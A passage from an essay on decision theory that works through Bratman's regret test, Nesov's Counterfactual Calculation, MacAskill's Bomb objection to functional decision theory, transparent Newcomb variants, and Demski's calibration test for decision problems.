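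Colin drops a judgement when he finds that it rested on false information, so he isn't obviously a rule worshipper. But he won't drop it merely because acting on it would now leave him worse off, and a critic may still see that as rule worship.

### Bratman's test of regret

The philosopher Michael Bratman also thinks rational people take their plans seriously, but he doesn't go as far as Gauthier. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009), Bratman begins from the fact that we use plans to organise our own lives and coordinate with other people. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he asks whether a prior policy can ever outweigh how a person now ranks her options. For example, a diner whose policy is to stop at one glass may prefer another once she has finished it.

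Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, describes two principles. The first is that you shouldn't form an intention if you believe you ought to abandon it when the time comes. The second is that whether you ought to abandon it depends on how you will rank your options then. If you accept both, you can't rationally intend to drink the toxin or resolve to resist a temptation that will change your ranking.

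A person could reject the second principle and go by the ranking she had when she made the resolution. Holton objects that this leaves too little for her to do when the time comes to act, and makes her "like a machine that is locked into the plan". The objection fits Ruth better than Colin. Resolute choice can mean either a power to bind oneself internally, which is close to what Ruth has, or sensitivity to one's earlier plans when deciding, which is closer to what Colin has.

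Bratman adds that you should keep to a plan if, when it is over, you would be glad you had kept to it and would regret having dropped it. The diner who stops at one glass will probably be glad the next morning, and would have regretted a second. But someone who drank the toxin would later see that the illness had gained her nothing. If she had poured it away, she would have $1,000,000 and nothing to regret. So Bratman's condition counts against drinking the toxin, and a person who foresees this can't rationally intend to drink it.

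If only money matters, Bratman's condition doesn't support paying the driver either, because a traveller who reached town and kept his $1,000 would be glad of it. Bratman's account shows how someone can rationally stick to a diet or a savings plan without being a calculator-like agent, but it offers little help to someone dealing with a predictor. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers agree a good theory should support resisting certain temptations, but that there is no such agreement about drinking the toxin.

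Holton also describes a case in which regret is a poor guide. Yuri loves Tonia when he is with Tonia and Lara when he is with Lara, and he breaks his vows to each in turn. He would do better to choose one and stay with her. But if he is easily contented, he will regret neither choice, and if he is never contented, he will regret both. Either way, his plan fails Bratman's condition, although keeping to it would be rational.

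Hinchman (2017) suggests another reason why an intention can be worth following even if the person would abandon it on reconsidering. When she forms it, she expects her later self to be "swept along" by a story she is taking part in. This is probably closer to how people usually carry out their plans than either Ruth's obedience or Colin's repeated deliberation. It is harder to imagine this leading someone to drink a vial of toxin after the money has arrived.

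### Counterfactual Calculation

Even an agent that wants to stay consistent may not know which of its conclusions to keep. Nesov shows this with another problem, Counterfactual Calculation. On a test, you must say whether the formula Q gives an even number. Q is too complicated for you to work out, and you have no reason to think either answer more likely. You enter the formula into an old calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time and makes its errors at random. It shows "even", so you write "even" on the test.

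Omega then asks you to consider the situation in which you entered the same formula on the same occasion but the calculator showed "odd". You must choose the answer Omega will write on the test sheet in that situation. Omega will ignore whatever the person taking the test there does.

You might choose "even". Suppose that each time you see "even", Omega takes one sheet from a situation that differs only in the calculator's random error, so that the calculator showed "odd". Q is a fixed number, so it is the same in both situations. You are 99 per cent sure that Q is even, so "even" has a 99 per cent chance of being right on that sheet. The calculator there has probably made a mistake, and you can correct it by choosing "even".

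You could also go back to your beliefs before you saw the display, as an agent following UDT would. Even and odd then had a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose that Omega will write your answer on every sheet where the calculator showed "odd", including those in situations where, for all you knew beforehand, Q was odd. The probabilities are:

P(Q is even and the display shows "odd") = 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

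P(Q is odd and the display shows "odd") = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

The display shows "odd" with probability 0.5, and the probability that it shows "odd" and Q is odd is 0.495. Q is therefore odd in 99 per cent of the cases where the display shows "odd", so you should choose "odd".

These answers differ partly because of how Omega selects the sheets. Suppose a UDT agent knows that Omega will alter only one sheet each time the calculator shows "even". Before seeing the display, the agent assigns a probability of 0.495 to Q being even and the calculator showing "even", and 0.005 to Q being odd and the calculator showing "even". It therefore chooses "even" as well.

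If Omega alters every sheet where the display shows "odd", an agent that has updated on seeing "even" may be unable to decide between the two answers. It is 99 per cent sure that Q is even, in which case its answer affects only the 1 per cent of sheets where the calculator made a mistake. If Q is odd, which has a 1 per cent chance, its answer affects 99 per cent of the sheets. If the agent wants as many correct sheets as possible, the two answers are equally good, because 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99.

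| Which sheets Omega alters | Best answer by beliefs before the display | Best answer by beliefs after seeing "even" |
|---|---|---|
| One for each time the calculator shows "even" | "Even" | "Even" |
| Every sheet where the calculator shows "odd" | "Odd" | Equally good |

Colin would have trouble with this problem even though he values consistency, because he can't be consistent with both his rule and his conclusion about Q. Before the test, he would have endorsed the rule "write what the calculator shows", which gives "odd" in the other situation. After seeing the display, he believes that Q is even, and since Q can't vary between situations, this belief gives "even" in both.

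If Q were 34 + 42, he could see that it was even and would have no reason to let a faulty display elsewhere change his answer. With a harder formula, his confidence comes entirely from a calculator reading that came out differently in the situation he is deciding for. On the updateless view, he should use the reading only to decide how to bet in situations where it appears. Nesov thinks this leaves something unexplained, because someone who reads "even" on a good calculator seems to have learned a fact about Q, and Q is the same number wherever anyone calculates it.

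## Should you keep to the policy when it brings a certain loss?

A wrong answer to Nesov's question loses a mark on a test. The stakes are higher in Bomb, a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, in which keeping to the best policy can mean burning to death.

You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free, but if there is a bomb in it, taking it will burn you slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise left it empty. She made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

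Let D be the value in dollars that you put on not burning to death. Before the predictor ran her simulation, your two simplest policies had these expected costs:

Always taking Left = 10⁻²⁴ × D

Always taking Right = $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶, which is roughly what the world economy would produce in a trillion years at its present size. Even people who feel that no sum of money could make up for burning to death will drive across town to save $100, and their chance of dying on the way is vastly greater than one in a trillion trillion.

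Now that the bomb is there, you can take Left and burn to death, or take Right and pay $100. Followers of CDT and EDT pay. According to MacAskill, a follower of FDT takes Left, because if its decision function gave "Left", the simulation would have chosen Left too and there would be no bomb.

### What does the simulation see?

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated you sees a bomb. One of his readers pointed out that the best policy depends on this.

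Suppose the predictor simulates you seeing an empty Left box. You can then adopt the policy of taking Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. In the simulation you take Left, so the predictor leaves the box empty and you pay nothing. If she makes her one mistake in a trillion trillion, you see the bomb and pay $100. Under UDT, you should therefore take Right when you see the bomb, just as you should under CDT.

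If the simulation sees a bomb, it follows that careful policy and takes Right. The predictor then puts a real bomb in Left, and you pay $100. To get a box for free, you must be willing to take Left even with a bomb in it.

| Your policy | Result if the simulation sees an empty box | Result if the simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | Free, with a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death | Free, with a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death |
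| Take Left only if it is empty | Free, with a 10⁻²⁴ chance of paying $100 | You almost certainly pay $100 |
| Always take Right | You pay $100 | You pay $100 |

MacAskill's objection works only if the simulation sees a bomb, so we assume from here on that it does. Even then, the predictor can't be this accurate about everyone. If someone always did the opposite of what the predictor's note predicted, every note that truthfully reported the prediction would turn out wrong. A reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* calculated that the predictor could leave such a person a truthful note less than once in a trillion trillion times.

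Newcomb's problem with glass boxes, which philosophers call transparent Newcomb, needs the same care. So far the predictor has filled the box according to what you would do on seeing it full, as she does in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. She could instead ask what you would do on seeing an empty box, or require you to take one box in both situations. If she never makes mistakes, the possible policies earn:

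| Your policy | She asks about a full box | She asks about an empty box | She requires one-boxing in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor considers only what you would do on seeing a full box, the best policies leave the $1,000 behind when the million is there. If she considers only what you would do on seeing an empty box, the best policy is to take both boxes when you see the million, but to leave the $1,000 behind when the box is empty. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, one in a hundred people who follow that policy will go home with nothing.

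Abram Demski lists these variations in *Coherent Care* (2026) and says they make little difference under most decision theories. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes whichever rule the predictor uses, but a follower of UDT needs to know the rule.

### The case for paying $100

MacAskill argues that any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the result of each act should choose the act with the best result. FDT violates this principle in Bomb. One objection is that nobody should be completely certain of anything. MacAskill replies that we can treat our evidence as certain, or restate the principle for people who are almost certain.

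Schwarz makes the same complaint about refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 to escape ruin. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he adds that an act's rating under FDT sometimes depends entirely on situations in which nobody performs it. In Bomb, for example, the reason for taking the box with the bomb is that if you took it, there would be no bomb in it.

Schwarz also describes a case called Procreation, which has no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. So under FDT he should have children, although he already exists and his decision can't change that. If he followed CDT instead, he would stay childless and avoid the misery.

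This resembles the hitchhiker's problem, with the father in the driver's place. But the driver rescues the traveller because she expects him to pay, whereas the father may not have thought about his son's choice at all. Someone who pays because the driver can see his disposition has no such reason to have children.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) offers another gruesome example. A predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep and simulates each of them. She wakes you only if she predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. She is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Let W be the value to you of waking up and C the cost of losing the leg. Then:

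Value of being someone who cuts = 0.999 × (W − C)

Value of being someone who refuses = 0.001 × W

Cutting off the leg is the better policy if waking up is worth even slightly more to you than your leg. According to the essay, that advantage is irrelevant once you have been awake for thirty years, because the chance that you are awake is already 100 per cent.

Several of MacAskill's readers replied that Guaranteed Payoffs would also stop the traveller from paying the driver, since he too is already safe. The loss is now a leg instead of $1,000, but the cases also differ in who benefits. The traveller's money goes to the driver, who saved his life, while nobody gains from the loss of the leg. If we think the traveller should pay mainly because he owes the driver, we can consistently say that he should pay and that we should keep the leg.

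Horror at the bomb may also be distorting our judgement. One reader suggested replacing it with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. Suppose the predictor is wrong once in a hundred times. A policy of taking Left then costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right costs $100. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, someone who sees the fine should still pay $100 to avoid it, but refusing no longer seems insane and looks more like paying Omega, which thoughtful people disagree about.

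CDT's defenders have a further difficulty if they rely on a principle of this kind. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post on Schwarz's blog, discusses the rule that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. This rule supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports the rule for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and that CDT breaks the rule for sequences, as when the buyer pays $0.20 to cancel the sale of two boxes. This argument doesn't apply to a follower of EDT, because Guaranteed Payoffs covers only agents who know what state the world is in, and EDT satisfies it.

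### Is it only a lost bet?

Demski compares the person who burns to a gambler who lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Losing doesn't show the bet was foolish. Another reader, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, said it would be just as unfair to call people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

But a passenger on a crashing plane has no choice to make. If someone offered him a parachute for $100, nobody would tell him to refuse it on the grounds that boarding had been sensible. A defender of taking Left can answer that being willing to buy a parachute did not raise the price of the flight, whereas being willing to take Right costs you $100 almost every time.

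The same reader's example of a coin bet fits better, because the loser still has a choice. It is counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes. A predictor pays you $2 for calling a fair coin correctly, but only if it forecasts that you would have paid $1 after a wrong call. Someone who pays after losing gains $0.50 per bet on average. Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to keep your dollar after losing, so if you accept the principle and the predictor knows it, you can't profit from such bets.

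This shows what the principle costs before the toss. It doesn't show that someone who has lost the toss and cares only about money has a reason to pay. Leong's objection to paying Omega applies here too.

Demski thinks the earlier odds remain relevant because MacAskill included them in the problem. If MacAskill had said only that Left would burn you and Right would cost $100, followers of FDT would take Right like everyone else. CDT and EDT treat the two descriptions as the same choice, but Demski thinks they differ because we can learn from the predictor's error rate how people come to face the bomb and how rarely someone who would take Left does so.

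MacAskill objects that relying on earlier beliefs gives absurd advice in ordinary life. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He says you should still choose avocado if you go by your old beliefs. Demski answers that the best policy by those beliefs was to choose whichever you turned out to like. This answers the sandwich objection, but in Bomb the best policy by your earlier beliefs is to take Left even after you see the bomb.

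A real person would have a simpler reason to take Right, which is that they doubt the predictor. If you value your life at $10,000,000, taking Left is a good policy only if it gives you less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting a bomb. Nobody could reasonably be that sure about a dead stranger's methods. So we may be confident that one should take Right partly because we don't believe MacAskill's figure for the predictor's error rate, and given that doubt, UDT also recommends Right.

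### Might you be the simulation?

*Critiques of FDT* denies that FDT followers who take Left know they will burn. If the simulation saw what you see, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you are the simulation, taking Left makes the predictor leave the real Left box empty.

The essay compares this to waking in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. In one room, a box contains $10,000, and in the other it contains a $100 fine. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. It makes no sense to ask what you should do if the coin landed tails, because you don't know how it landed. The essay says someone facing the bomb is in the same position.

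In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, the policies CDT recommends to followers who reason in this way include the one that was best in advance.

In Bomb, however, this reasoning can support either box. Suppose you care about your real self even if you are the simulation. If you are disposed to take Left, your simulation always sees a bomb, but your real self sees one only once in a trillion trillion times. On seeing a bomb, you should therefore be almost certain that you are the simulation, so you should take Left. If you are disposed to take Right, your simulation sees a bomb and your real self almost always does too, so you are about equally likely to be either. Switching to Left would then give you a 50 per cent chance of saving $100 and a 50 per cent chance of burning to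 death, so you should take Right. The argument therefore gives you a reason to take Left only if you would take it anyway.

The result is different with glass boxes. If the predictor is perfect and predicts what someone would do on seeing a full box, a person disposed to take both never sees the million in reality. If such a person seems to see it, they should conclude that they are the simulation and take one box, so that their real self gets $1,000,000. Simulation therefore gives a follower of CDT a good reason to take one box here, since the simulation's choice can gain $1,000,000 while the real person gives up only $1,000.

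Both calculations assume that a simulation cares what happens to the real person. *When to take one box, when to take two* makes a similar assumption in one example, where the simulated participant receives whatever the real one gets. But a purely selfish simulation that will end as soon as it chooses gains nothing by saving someone else $100. If you are selfish in this way, you should take Right, because your choice matters to you only if you are real. One of MacAskill's readers observed that UDT can't represent such selfishness, since it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another replied that, before opening her eyes, a selfish person would still have committed herself to taking Left. The first reader conceded this, but noted that she had in fact made no such commitment.

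*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case you know you aren't the simulation. Defenders can reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person would be conscious too. But the predictor might not have used a simulation. A reader of *Critiques of FDT* suggested that she could have deduced your choice by studying your brain. You would then have no particular reason to think you were a simulation, yet FDT would still recommend Left, so the possibility of being simulated can't be FDT's basic reason for that advice.

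It also doesn't help the person whose choice the predictor gets wrong. This person and the bomb are both real, but the person concludes that they are almost certainly a simulation, and burns. Their belief may have been reasonable, but if so, they are like Demski's unlucky gambler.

### Can the case arise at all?

Some defenders of FDT reply that a person with the right policy never meets the bomb. If the predictor were perfect, she would never put a bomb in front of someone who would take Left, so being willing to take Left would ensure that you never burned. This idea comes from MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange in which Soares answers questions about FDT. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California.)

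MacAskill's predictor isn't perfect, so someone who would take Left can still face the bomb. One of his readers amended the slogan to say that decisions are for making bad outcomes *unlikely*. The amended slogan is true, but it leads back to the argument about the lost bet.

Demski's *Coherent Care* develops the idea into a test of whether a decision problem is fair for a particular agent. Philosophers usually describe a problem by giving an agent some beliefs and a list of options. Demski also wants to know how the agent came to face the problem. We should be able to put any agent into the problem, work out what would happen, and compare the results with the beliefs we gave it. If they match, he calls the problem *calibrated* for that agent. Otherwise the agent has chosen based on false information, and we shouldn't blame its decision theory for a bad result.

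In the glass-box problem with a perfect predictor, the predictor decides whether to fill the box based on what the agent would do on seeing it full. A CDT agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, so the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent sees this and gets $1,000. A UDT agent sees a full box and gets $1,000,000. Both agents have true beliefs about whether the box is full, so the problem is calibrated for both and we can compare their earnings.

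The predictor considered how the CDT follower would react to a full box, but the full box never appeared. Demski's preferred test allows this because it checks an agent's beliefs only against situations that actually occur.

The smoking lesion, an old example that philosophers use against EDT, does worse. Like the gene in Topper's coffee example, a lesion causes both the habit and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Suppose that half the population has the lesion and that everyone who has it gets cancer, while nobody else does. Of those with the lesion, 90 per cent smoke, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. So 90 per cent of smokers have the lesion and only 10 per cent of non-smokers do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and cancer is as bad as losing $1,000,000. By EDT's formula:

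V(smoke) = $1,000 − 0.9 × $1,000,000 = −$899,000

V(don't smoke) = −0.1 × $1,000,000 = −$100,000

A simple follower of EDT gives up smoking. A follower of CDT smokes, because that is worth $1,000 more with or without the lesion.

If a thousand followers of CDT face this problem, all of them smoke, and about 500 have the lesion. We told them that 90 per cent of smokers have it, but for smokers like them the figure is 50 per cent. The lesion can't be what makes them smoke, since those without it smoke too. The problem is therefore miscalibrated for followers of CDT, unless they believe that the statistics don't apply to them.

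It is miscalibrated for followers of EDT as well. If a thousand of them give up smoking, about 500 still have the lesion, not 100. None of them smokes, so their behaviour is no evidence of what smoking would indicate. Demski suggests assuming that everyone has a small chance of doing each act by accident. If accidents are equally common with and without the lesion, half of the accidental smokers have it. Smoking is then no longer bad news, and a follower of EDT should smoke too.

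*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* uses the smoking lesion to argue that followers of EDT are sometimes better off than followers of FDT, because they are less likely to smoke and so are healthier on average. But giving up smoking doesn't remove the lesion. Followers of EDT would be healthier only if people without the lesion were more likely to adopt EDT.

David Lewis doubted that a decision theory should set such problems aside. He accepted that they can't arise for fully rational agents who know their own minds, but he thought a theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. A smoker who doesn't know what drives her might well believe that the statistics apply to her, and she can still use CDT to conclude that giving up won't help. Demski replies that nobody designing an agent would give it false beliefs about itself on purpose. He admits that real agents are often mistaken, but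 thinks we should then ask whether they could learn the truth from experience.

Demski also considers a stricter test, which counts the situations that a predictor only imagines. The glass-box problem fails this test because, when the predictor imagines a CDT follower seeing the million, the imagined agent falsely believes that the box is full. To pass, the agent must know only that the box *appears* full and must correctly judge its own chance of being real. It can then choose well by ordinary updating, as in the argument about being a simulation. Demski prefers the looser test because it covers more problems, but he says that both seem to capture something meaningful. Neither test is neutral, since the looser one favours UDT and the stricter one favours theories that update.

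Bomb passes the looser test even for people who would take Left, because on the rare occasions when one of them reads the note and sees a bomb, the bomb is really there. Defenders of FDT therefore can't use the test to dismiss the case. Demski would weigh each such death against the $100 that everyone else with the same policy saves, and that comparison favours Left by an enormous margin. MacAskill can accept this calculation and still advise the person looking at the bomb to pay $100.
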